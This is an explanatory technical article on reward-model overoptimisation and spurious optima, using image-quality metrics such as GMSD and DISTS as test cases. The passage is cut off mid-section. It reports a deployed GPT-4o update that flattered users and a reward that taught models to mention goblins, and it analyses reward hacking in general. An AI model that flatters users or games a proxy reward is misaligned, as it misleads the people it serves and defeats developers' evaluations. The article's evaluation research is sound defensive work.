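# Detecting spurious optima in learned reward models under optimisation pressure

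## Proxy objectives, optimisation pressure and spurious optima

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a numerical score to an output, such as an answer to a question. Developers usually train it on human comparisons, then use its scores to train another system or to pick among that system's outputs. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of the quality people care about. For a given prompt, the outputs that would deserve the top score make up the acceptable set. Strong optimisation of the score may lead to a spurious optimum, which is an output outside that set that scores at or near the best attainable value.

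Image quality research has a version of this problem that is easy to check. A full-reference metric scores an image by comparing it with a known good original, while a no-reference metric uses only the image itself. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested whether full-reference metrics could recover the reference. They started from a bad image, optimised the metric, and checked whether this restored the original. For many metrics, it did not. Text is harder to check because a prompt seldom has one right answer. A good answer can still serve as a reference, though other answers may equal or beat it.

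Image metrics and language reward models are more alike than their names suggest. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, since both take generated content and return a score for how good it is. The paper also finds that less than 10% of the two fields' citations are to each other. Before reward models became common, researchers trained translation, captioning and summarisation systems directly on metrics of word overlap with a reference text. Some of these systems learned to write disfluent text that maximised the score.

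### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Training by trial and error needs a score for every output the system tries, and nobody can pay people to grade them all. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), developers ask people to compare answers rather than write ideal ones because picking the better of two is much easier. Ideal answers are slow and costly to write, and for tone, politeness or harmlessness there often isn't a single correct one.

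The usual way to turn such choices into a score is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it sets the probability of the observed choice to

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. A difference of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Fitting means finding the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. In practice developers often take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and attach one that returns a single number.

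The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the fit. A raw score therefore means little on its own, and there is no known score that a perfect answer should get, whereas a perfect match to a reference image has a distance of zero. A constant offset is harmless, unlike errors that change the ranking of outputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks outputs just as the true reward does, so choosing the top scorer from a larger sample can't systematically lower quality.

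A comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues use the running example of a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking recent sources. The second answer won, and it is correct, but it is also longer and more hedged. A reward model that had learned to reward longer, more hedged answers would fit this pair as well as one that had learned to reward correct answers, and only other pairs could distinguish the two.

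### Applying pressure

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for high-scoring outputs. It comes from gradient steps on the pixels in the image test, and mostly from reinforcement learning or selection among samples with language models.

The reinforcement-learning loop is simple in outline, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Since the reward model is imperfect, developers commonly add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's distribution of outputs has moved from that of its starting model. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\pi$ for the optimised one, the objective for a prompt is

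$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the model near its start, and a small $\lambda$ lets it chase the reward. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

The solution multiplies each output's starting probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. A constant added to every reward cancels in that division. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, but it is convenient for seeing what a given amount of optimisation pressure would do.

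Best-of-n samples $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the resulting KL divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats (units of information in natural logarithms) for a thousand samples. Beirami and colleagues, whom Wahi cites, prove that the same expression is an upper bound. Best-of-n can only return outputs that the starting model could have produced. Whether it finds a rare bad output depends on how rare that output is and how large $n$ is.

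Developers can also apply optimisation pressure by revising a prompt and keeping the revisions that score well. Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for rationales from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy score while true quality falls. Observing it requires an independent measure of true quality, and human labels are too expensive for the many measurements involved. Gao and colleagues therefore used a larger "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality, and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

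### Three kinds of spurious optimum

A search can end at a bad output for three different reasons, and the remedies have little in common.

The search may have stopped at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although better-scoring outputs exist elsewhere. The scorer may still rank the best outputs correctly. This case fits the definition of a spurious optimum only loosely, because "best attainable" then means the best that this search can reach from its starting point. A different starting point or a better search method may lead to higher-scoring outputs.

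Good and bad outputs may also share the global optimum. Ding and colleagues describe the failed recoveries in their test as "either local, or global but non-unique". The non-unique case arises when a metric first reduces an image to a shorter description and loses something that matters, so that different images get the same description. The image-quality papers call such a mapping surjective, but the standard term is non-injective (a textbook surjection reaches every point of its target). GMSD, one of the metrics in the comparison, measures how similar two images' local gradients are at each location and uses the standard deviation of those similarities as its score. An image with a large distortion that is the same everywhere has a standard deviation of zero, which is the best possible score. More search won't help, because the original gets the same score.

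In the remaining case, only bad outputs reach the global optimum. A distance to a good reference output rules this out if the reference has the smallest possible distance to itself, because the reference is then always optimal. A reward model has no such guarantee. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n, shows a response to a mathematics question that a reward model placed at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored. The response was long, worked through several steps, ignored the required format and got the answer wrong. A more direct response in the right format scored lower. This example doesn't establish which output scores highest, but one would expect a harder search to find more outputs like it.

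The score of a known good output helps to distinguish these cases. If the search result scores lower, the search failed. Equal scores suggest a shared optimum. If the result scores higher, either the scorer overrates a bad output or the search found something better than the known good output, and someone has to read the result to tell which.

### An example with three outputs

Gans illustrates the problem with a prompt that has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, on which A scores 0.2, B 0.3 and C 1.0. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output is the unique global optimum of the proxy reward.

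Suppose the starting model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. (These are illustrative values; Gans uses 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02.) Expected quality at the start is

$$0.60 \times 0.9 + 0.38 \times 0.6 + 0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.776$$

We apply the exponential formula with $\lambda = 0.02$. Only differences in reward matter, so we measure each reward relative to A's. The factors are 1 for A, $\exp(-0.14/0.02) = e^{-7} \approx 0.0009$ for B and $\exp(0.02/0.02) = e \approx 2.718$ for C. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.6000, 0.0003 and 0.0544, which sum to 0.6547. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.916, 0.001 and 0.083, and expected quality rises to about 0.86.

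With $\lambda = 0.005$ the factors become 1, $e^{-28}$ (effectively zero) and $e^{4} \approx 54.6$. The products are 0.600, 0 and 1.092, with a sum of 1.692. The probabilities are now 0.355, 0 and 0.645, and expected quality is

$$0.355 \times 0.9 + 0.645 \times 0.4 \approx 0.58$$

which is well below where the model started. The same calculation at other values of $\lambda$ fills in the curve:

| $\lambda$ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected reward | Expected quality |
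|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 | 0.567 | 0.776 |
| 0.1 | 0.835 | 0.130 | 0.034 | 0.602 | 0.844 |
| 0.04 | 0.931 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.619 | 0.869 |
| 0.02 | 0.916 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.622 | 0.858 |
| 0.01 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.198 | 0.624 | 0.801 |
| 0.005 | 0.355 | 0.000 | 0.645 | 0.633 | 0.577 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Expected reward goes up in every row. Someone watching only that column would see a small, steady gain all the way down.

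The early gain reverses because the proxy correctly scores A above B by 0.14 but wrongly scores C above A by 0.02. Mild optimisation pressure is enough to act on the larger gap, so the early gain comes from moving probability away from B. Once B has gone, the only way to raise the proxy reward is to move probability from A to C. Lowering $\lambda$ allows differences that were previously too small to matter to affect the policy.

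Best-of-n on the same three outputs behaves similarly. It returns C whenever the sample contains C, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. Expected quality peaks at about 0.85 with four samples, then falls to 0.58 with fifty and 0.47 with a hundred.

If C's reward were 0.62 instead, A and C would tie. The exponential factor would then be the same for both, so their probabilities would stay in the ratio 0.60 to 0.02 however small $\lambda$ gets, and expected quality would settle at about 0.88. The shared optimum would do little damage here because the starting model already favoured the good output. A gradient search that begins from random noise has no starting model, so it may land on either.

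### Goodhart's law

This pattern is called Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives two wordings of it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rephrased this in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the three-output example, the regularity is the correlation between reward and quality, which is about 0.87 under the starting probabilities.

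*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four ways that optimising a proxy can fail to serve the goal. In the regressional kind, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes outputs out of the range where the correlation held. In the causal kind, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. In the adversarial kind, another agent games the proxy for its own ends.

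Regressional error alone may be fairly mild. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The gold reward then keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. Their measured curves did turn down, so this case does not fully explain them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* identifies heavy-tailed error as one possible cause. If the gap between measure and goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top values.

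The severity of the outcome can also vary. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the outcome weak when the goal's value stays below its maximum during optimisation, and strong when it falls towards its minimum. By that standard the original example is strong, since expected quality goes to 0.4, and the version with a tie is weak. Wahi cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which some imperfect proxies give steady improvement and others an immediate decline, rather than a rise followed by a fall.

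### Why held-out accuracy misses all three

Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the comparisons and counting how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. In the example, the proxy would score about 92% on pairs of different outputs drawn from the starting model, because it orders A and B correctly and gets only the 8% of pairs that include C wrong. If the rewards were Bradley–Terry scores, the error that causes the failure would also look trivial, because a gap of 0.02 means a predicted preference of only 50.5% for C over A. But at $\lambda = 0.005$, the exponential formula multiplies C's odds against A by 55 for the same gap.

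Accuracy on fresh pairs from the optimised model isn't a reliable gauge either. At $\lambda = 0.02$, nearly all differing pairs are A against C, so accuracy drops below 1% even though expected quality is still higher than at the start.

An output with a 2% chance is easy to catch. Among a thousand differing pairs, about eighty would include C, and anyone who read through the mistakes would notice it. But real answer spaces are far larger, and Wahi observes that an output can have positive probability and still be too rare to appear in any practical number of samples. A test set drawn from ordinary outputs may not include such an output, whether it ties with good answers or beats them. Measuring held-out accuracy also involves no search, so it can't show where a search would get stuck in a local optimum.

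In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favour agreeable responses. Offline evaluations "generally looked good", as did trials with a small number of users, but a few expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. It began to withdraw the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, so the case is better evidence of a gap in the evaluations than of how much any one signal contributed.

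OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The company compared outputs for the same problem with and without the creature words, and the reward tended to score the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt. This targeted check was easy to set up because users and staff had already noticed the words. When no one has noticed a pattern, testers have to search actively for high-scoring outputs.

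To detect spurious optima, the tester first states which outputs should score best, because without that target no high-scoring output can be called spurious. The tester then searches from bad starting points, with enough optimisation pressure to reach the top of the score. Someone judges the outputs this search finds by a standard other than the score. If they are bad, the developers repair the reward model and the tester runs the search again, because the repaired model may have new optima.

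## Stating what the best output should be before testing

With a full-reference metric, the original image is available and ought to get the best score, so the target seems easy to state. Checking whether other images also get that score is harder.

### When only the reference can score perfectly

Many full-reference metrics compute a score in two steps. A function $f$ turns each image into a list of features, and a distance $d$ compares the two lists:

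$$D(x,y) = d\big(f(x), f(y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the reference, $y$ is the image under test, and zero is the best possible score. Suppose $d$ is zero only when the two lists are identical. Then $D(x,y)=0$ implies $f(x)=f(y)$. If $f$ is also injective, so that different images always have different features, then $f(x)=f(y)$ implies $y=x$, and the reference is the only image with a perfect score.

If $f$ maps different images to the same features, every image with the same features as the reference gets a perfect score. For example, an $f$ that replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average turns both (15, 15) and (0, 30) into 15. A plain grey area and a striped one can therefore have identical features, and no choice of $d$ can separate them.

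The argument applies only when the score is exactly zero. Mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, uses the pixels themselves as features, so only the reference scores zero, but it ranks the other images poorly. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (Duanmu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows seven altered versions of one photograph, all with an error of about 300. The version with stretched contrast looks fine, while the blurred, noisy and heavily compressed versions look much worse. A search that stops at an error of about 300, rather than reaching zero, could have ended at any of the seven.

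### How GMSD gives damaged images a perfect score

Gradient magnitude similarity deviation (GMSD) breaks the argument at both steps. Xue, Mou and colleagues (2013) introduced it as a fast metric that compares gradients, which measure how sharply brightness changes around each pixel. If $m_r(i)$ and $m_d(i)$ are the gradient magnitudes of the reference and the distorted image at location $i$, the similarity there is

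$$\mathrm{GMS}(i) = \frac{2\,m_r(i)\,m_d(i) + c}{m_r(i)^2 + m_d(i)^2 + c}$$

where $c = 0.0026$ keeps the fraction stable when both gradients are tiny. Equal gradients give a similarity of 1, the maximum. The final score is the standard deviation of these similarities over the whole image, and lower is better.

Xue and colleagues used the deviation instead of the mean because blur and compression damage some parts of a picture more than others, and they expected this unevenness to track perceived quality. In one of their comparisons, people rated a noisy photograph clearly above a blurred one. The mean similarities were almost the same, at 0.885 and 0.875, but the deviations, 0.142 and 0.195, separated the two in the right order. Over three databases of human ratings, GMSD had an average rank correlation of 0.924 with the ratings, the highest of 13 metrics, compared with 0.895 for the mean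 of the same similarities.

However, as mentioned earlier, damage that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score. Imagine an image with four locations and a similarity of 0.6 at each. (Cutting every gradient to a third has this effect where $c$ is negligible, since $\frac{2/3}{1 + 1/9} = 0.6$.) All four values equal their mean, so the deviation is 0. Now repair three of the locations, which gives similarities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.6. The mean is 0.9 and the deviation is

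$$\sqrt{\frac{3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.03} \approx 0.17$$

The score has got worse, although less of the image is damaged. Repairing the locations one at a time gives the following:

| Locations repaired | Similarities | Mean | Deviation (GMSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
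| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Repairing all four at the same rate would keep the deviation at zero throughout, so a gradient search that starts from the uniformly damaged image has no downhill direction to follow.

In real photographs, a plain loss of contrast doesn't produce a perfectly constant map as in the example, because in flat areas both gradients are close to zero, $c$ dominates the fraction, and the similarity stays near 1. The weakness still seems to affect ordinary test images. For the contrast changes in one of the three databases, GMSD's rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.466, against 0.663 for the mean.

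Using the mean would fix the problem with the constant map but not the flaw in $f$. Gradient magnitudes don't record how bright an area is, or whether brightness is rising or falling. A photographic negative has the same gradient magnitudes as the original, so every similarity is 1 (border pixels aside) and the negative scores as perfect under either method. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes the lost brightness information as essential to how people judge images, and GMSD failed badly in its test of recovering a reference image from noise.

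Xue and colleagues expected GMSD to be easier to optimise than the widely used structural similarity index (SSIM) because its formula is simpler, and they suggested using it to design compression and restoration systems. GMSD agreed well with human ratings, but the rating databases contain ordinary distortions and few images that are damaged equally everywhere, so they barely tested how it scores uniform damage. *Mean Deviation Similarity Index* (Ziaei Nafchi, Shahkolaei and colleagues, 2016) adopted a more general form of deviation pooling and applied it to gradient and colour similarities. Any score based only on deviation is zero when the similarity map is constant, whichever features the map compares.

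### When several images should score well

Requiring a unique optimum can also be a mistake. Few viewers will mind if a reproduced photograph of a lawn has every blade of grass in a different place. Ding and colleagues compared a compressed copy of a grass image with a fresh sample of the same grass. People preferred the fresh sample, but the compressed copy scored better on eight existing metrics, including GMSD and SSIM.

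Their own metric, Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS), tolerates such swaps. It passes both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects, which produces feature maps for each image. DISTS compares the average value of each map, which captures texture, and how closely corresponding maps vary together, which captures structure. The developers set the weights on these comparisons by training DISTS to match human quality ratings and to give a small distance between patches from the same texture photograph.

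Comparing averages is designed to treat some different images as the same. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values but only 1,475 averages, so a great many images share the same averages. Ding and colleagues adjusted random images to match only these averages of a texture photograph, and the results looked much like the original texture.

Yet DISTS still has a unique zero. The developers added the raw pixels to the network's features, which makes $f$ injective, and the distance has to use those pixels too. For the raw pixels, the structural comparison is

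$$s(x,y) = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances of the two images and $\sigma_{xy}$ is their covariance. It equals 1 only if $\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\sigma_{xy} = 0$. The left side is the variance of $x - y$, so the images can differ only by a constant, and the comparison of averages then forces that constant to zero. If training had pushed the weights on the raw pixels to zero, this guarantee would have gone, so the developers kept those weights at 0.02 or above.

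A swapped patch of grass therefore gets a small distance but not zero. The target can be a threshold $\varepsilon$ below which every image belongs to the acceptable set $A(x)$:

$$\{\,y : D(x,y) \le \varepsilon\,\} \subseteq A(x)$$

Ideally, every acceptable image would also fall below the threshold. A metric that puts some of them above it undervalues those images, but this doesn't lead a search to bad ones. SSIM appears to undervalue resampled textures in this way. Ding and colleagues asked ten people to rank altered versions of ten textures, including fresh crops, and found that the rank correlation with people's judgments was 0.31 for SSIM and 0.91 for DISTS. They built that dataset themselves, but DISTS also did better on an existing texture dataset, at 0.92 against 0.62.

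An invariance is a kind of change that leaves the score the same or nearly the same. The tester has to separate the wanted invariances from the unwanted ones, and can't do this with mathematics alone. Duanmu and colleagues describe how researchers widened the class of changes they treated as leaving an image's structure intact, from brightness and contrast to geometric transformations and texture resampling. They see no unique way to define this class. Which invariances are wanted also depends on the image's purpose. A rearranged bed of pebbles is fine in a holiday photograph, but makes the image useless for surveying how a flood moved the pebbles.

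Building a wanted invariance into a metric can also introduce unwanted ones. GTI-CNN, another neural metric, was designed to treat images that differ by small geometric changes as the same. According to Ding and colleagues, this also discarded a substantial amount of structure that matters to viewers.

Once the tester has a list of changes, they can do much of the checking without a search by applying each change to the reference, computing the score, and looking for bad changes that score nearly perfectly. A photographic negative takes seconds to make and would have exposed the flaw in GMSD. The search is for finding changes that nobody thought to list.

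The reference may not be the best image. Duanmu and colleagues point out that similarity to an original is the same as quality only if the original is perfect. On visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the reference's information survives, an unaltered copy scores 1 and their contrast-stretched photograph scores 1.115. They agree that the stretched version looks better. In such a case, the acceptable set includes images better than the reference, and a perfect match no longer gets the highest score.

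### A target for a language reward model

Language reward models are nearly always in this position. Good answers may share few words, so the tester describes the acceptable set by its properties. For the earlier question about South Africa's president, an acceptable answer must name the right person, but it can be any length, with or without advice to check recent sources. A detailed, well-hedged answer that names the wrong person is outside the set, however high it scores. People will disagree about borderline answers, but the tester can still identify obvious failures from the clear cases.

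The reward alone does not provide a target. Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in it, as explained earlier, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that this constant can differ between prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, and two answers to another prompt have rewards of −3.0 and −4.5. Adding 5 to the second pair alone would give both pairs the same rewards and fit the data just as well, so the comparisons are no evidence that the answer at 2.0 is better than the one at −3.0.

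Developers can fix the constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores of the compared items sum to zero. Zero is then the average score of those items, which might all be bad.

Even the differences between rewards depend on which items people compared. For a fixed set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) cites the classical condition that the graph of comparisons must be strongly connected, which means that however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If people compare poems only with poems and essays only with essays, their choices can't show how a poem's reward should relate to an essay's. A neural reward model still gives each a reward, because it computes rewards from features of the text, but the difference between them comes from the model's generalisation rather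 than from recorded choices. A strong search may well end at text that no one compared with an ordinary answer.

Nor does anyone know the maximum. With a limit on length there are finitely many possible answers, so one of them must have the highest reward, but there are far too many to score. The tester therefore collects several reference answers, takes the one with the highest reward as $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and states the target as a comparison within the prompt:

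$$r(x,y) < r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{for every } y \notin A(x)$$

The prompt's arbitrary constant appears on both sides and cancels. Acceptable answers may score above the reference, but an unacceptable answer that does so violates the target, and the search tries to find one. Using several references makes the test fairer, because a reward model may underrate any one good answer for its style or length, and bad answers could then outscore it without scoring near the top.

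### Why the target can't be an unexploitable proxy

A more ambitious tester might ask for a proxy that can be optimised in any way without ever reducing true quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a proxy exists. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions, possibly at random. A language model is a policy whose actions are its answers. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

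$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each adding 1 to the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as each policy is a fixed choice of rooms. If the robot can also choose at random, that proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic half the time earns 0.5 on both rewards, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

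Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where the probabilities of all actions can vary a little in every direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they order all the policies identically or if one gives every policy the same value. The set of all policies that choose actions based only on the current state contains an open set. So does the set of policies whose reward is close to the best attainable, so ignoring low-scoring policies doesn't avoid the problem.

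The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action. If two linear functions don't order the policies identically, some small change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. This can happen even when the proxy ranks every single output correctly. Take the earlier outputs A, B and C, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and a new proxy that scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. A policy that always returns B has a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true quality of 0.6. A policy that returns A 30% of the time and C otherwise has 0.55 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers quality, so the rewards are hackable. But fully optimising this proxy leads to A, the best output, so there is no spurious optimum.

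A nontrivial proxy for the true reward on answers to a set of prompts is unhackable only if it equals the true reward times a positive number, plus a constant for each prompt. Bradley–Terry training would produce such a proxy if people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and unlimited comparisons covered every answer. Real reward models have errors, and almost any error violates this condition.

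The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It assumes nothing about the optimiser. Any reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small, even if it is between policies that no training run would visit. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. They also show that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. The proof shows only that such a proxy exists, and training on comparisons may not find one.

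They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that developers should restrict the policies or the amount of optimisation and validate the result before deployment. Unhackability is useless as a pass mark for a test because practically every learned reward would fail, including harmless ones like the proxy that leads to A.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets an achievable standard for proxies. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before optimisation. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising for the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and uses it to state a guarantee for its own repair method.

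This standard can miss a spurious optimum when the base policy is poor. If a model starts with answers worse than C and ends up always returning C, its true reward has risen even though C is outside the acceptable set. A tester can therefore require both that quality doesn't fall below its starting level and that the top-scoring outputs are acceptable.

The tester also has to say how much optimisation pressure the proxy should withstand. In the earlier example, where the proxy wrongly ranked C above A, mild pressure raised expected quality and so met the base-policy standard, but strong pressure lowered expected quality below its starting level.

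## Running the reference recovery test on an image-quality metric

To run the reference recovery test, a tester treats the pixels of an image as unknowns and adjusts them until the metric gives its best score. Ding and colleagues take an undistorted photograph $x$ and a bad starting image $y_0$, and search for

$$y^* = \arg\min_y D(x, y)$$

where $D$ is the metric, written so that a lower score is better. Only the pixels of $y$ change during the search. At each step the solver computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel, which tells it whether making that pixel slightly brighter or darker would lower the score, and then it moves all the pixels:

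$$y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\,\nabla_y D(x, y_t)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how much each update changes the image. When the score stops improving, the tester checks that the final score is better than the starting score, then compares the final image with $x$.

Mean squared error makes a good control. Its gradient at each pixel is proportional to the pixel's distance from its target, so each step moves every pixel the same fraction of the way there. If that fraction is 10%, a pixel at 200 with a target of 100 moves to 190, then 181, and is within one brightness level of the target after 44 steps. If the test doesn't recover the photograph under mean squared error, the tester's code has a bug, and results for other metrics can't be trusted until it is fixed.

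### Why the test uses two starting points

Ding and colleagues ran each search from white Gaussian noise and again from a JPEG-compressed copy of the reference. Noise contains nothing of the photograph, so any structure in the final image must have come from the metric. The JPEG copy already has roughly the right brightness in each area, which makes recovery easier. But only the JPEG start can show that optimising the metric made a recognisable picture worse, because almost any picture looks better than noise.

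Gradient descent doesn't change anything that has no effect on the score, and this can make a flawed metric look good. In the earlier example, the features are the averages of neighbouring pixels. Suppose the reference is (15, 15) and the metric is the squared difference between its average and the candidate's. The gradient is the same for both of the candidate's pixels, so they rise or fall together and the gap between them never changes. A search that starts at (5, 35) ends at (0, 30), and one that starts at (12, 14) ends at (14, 16). Both results have an average of 15 and therefore a perfect score, but the second is close to the reference only because the search started close to it.

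Photographs gave the same pattern. Metrics that fail to distinguish some images recovered more structure when the test started from the JPEG copy than when it started from noise, so a tester who started only from compressed images would overrate these metrics.

### Results for the seventeen metrics

Ding and colleagues chose 17 metrics from four families and left out a fifth, the fusion metrics, which combine existing metrics into one score. In every search the final image scored substantially better than the starting image, so all 17 would have passed a check of the score alone.

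| Family | Metrics | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Error visibility (distances between pixels, or between transformed versions of them) | MAD, PAMSE, NLPD | PAMSE and NLPD recover the reference; MAD is sensitive to the start |
| Structural similarity (agreement between local patterns) | MS-SSIM, CW-SSIM, FSIM, SFF, GMSD, VSI, MCSD | MS-SSIM recovers the reference; GMSD fails badly from noise; SFF makes the JPEG copy worse; CW-SSIM, FSIM and VSI are sensitive to the start; MCSD's result appears only as images |
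| Information-theoretic (how much of the reference's information survives) | IFC, VIF | Results appear only as images |
| Neural networks | GTI-CNN, DeepIQA, PieAPP, LPIPS, DISTS | DISTS recovers the reference; LPIPS recovers most of it; GTI-CNN, DeepIQA and PieAPP make the JPEG copy worse |

Ding, Ma and colleagues name the four metrics that left the picture looking worse than the JPEG copy in an earlier preprint of the same study, *Comparison of Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*: SFF, GTI-CNN, DeepIQA and PieAPP. Three of these are neural networks trained on human judgments or quality scores. GTI-CNN passes an image through four stages that each filter it, keep only some of the values and set the negative ones to zero. Too few numbers remain at the end to determine the image, so the search can fill in the rest arbitrarily.

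LPIPS and DISTS both compare features from VGG, a network trained to recognise objects. Ding and colleagues report in the paper that introduced DISTS that LPIPS recovered most structures and details from noise but left visible artefacts. DISTS recovered the reference from both starting points. Unlike LPIPS, DISTS includes the raw pixels among its features, which probably explains the difference. But the two metrics also compare features in different ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

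The preprint describes metrics with injective mappings as "guaranteed" to recover the reference. The published version changes this to "able to" recover it, which is safer. Injectivity can ensure that only the reference has a perfect score, but not that gradient descent will reach the reference from a given starting point.

Ding and colleagues used the test to screen metrics for a larger training experiment, but they didn't apply it strictly. They kept GMSD even though it failed to recover the reference when optimisation started from noise. PAMSE did recover the reference, but they dropped it, presumably because they also removed metrics with similar designs.

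### Telling a stuck search from a shared optimum

When the final image is wrong, its score helps explain why. An imperfect score suggests that the search got stuck in a local optimum, while a perfect score means that the optimum isn't unique. The preprint attributes local optima to the metric's non-convexity (roughly, a landscape with more than one valley).

A numerical search rarely reaches exactly zero, so the tester needs a tolerance. The tester can set it by scoring a few copies of the reference with changes too small to see, such as a random shift of one brightness level in each pixel. A final image that scores at least as well as these copies can be treated as having a perfect score. The tester should also compute $D(x,x)$, the reference's score against itself, instead of assuming that it equals the nominal best value.

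If the score is short of perfect, the search may simply have stopped too soon. To check, the tester can blend the final image with the reference in small steps and score each blend:

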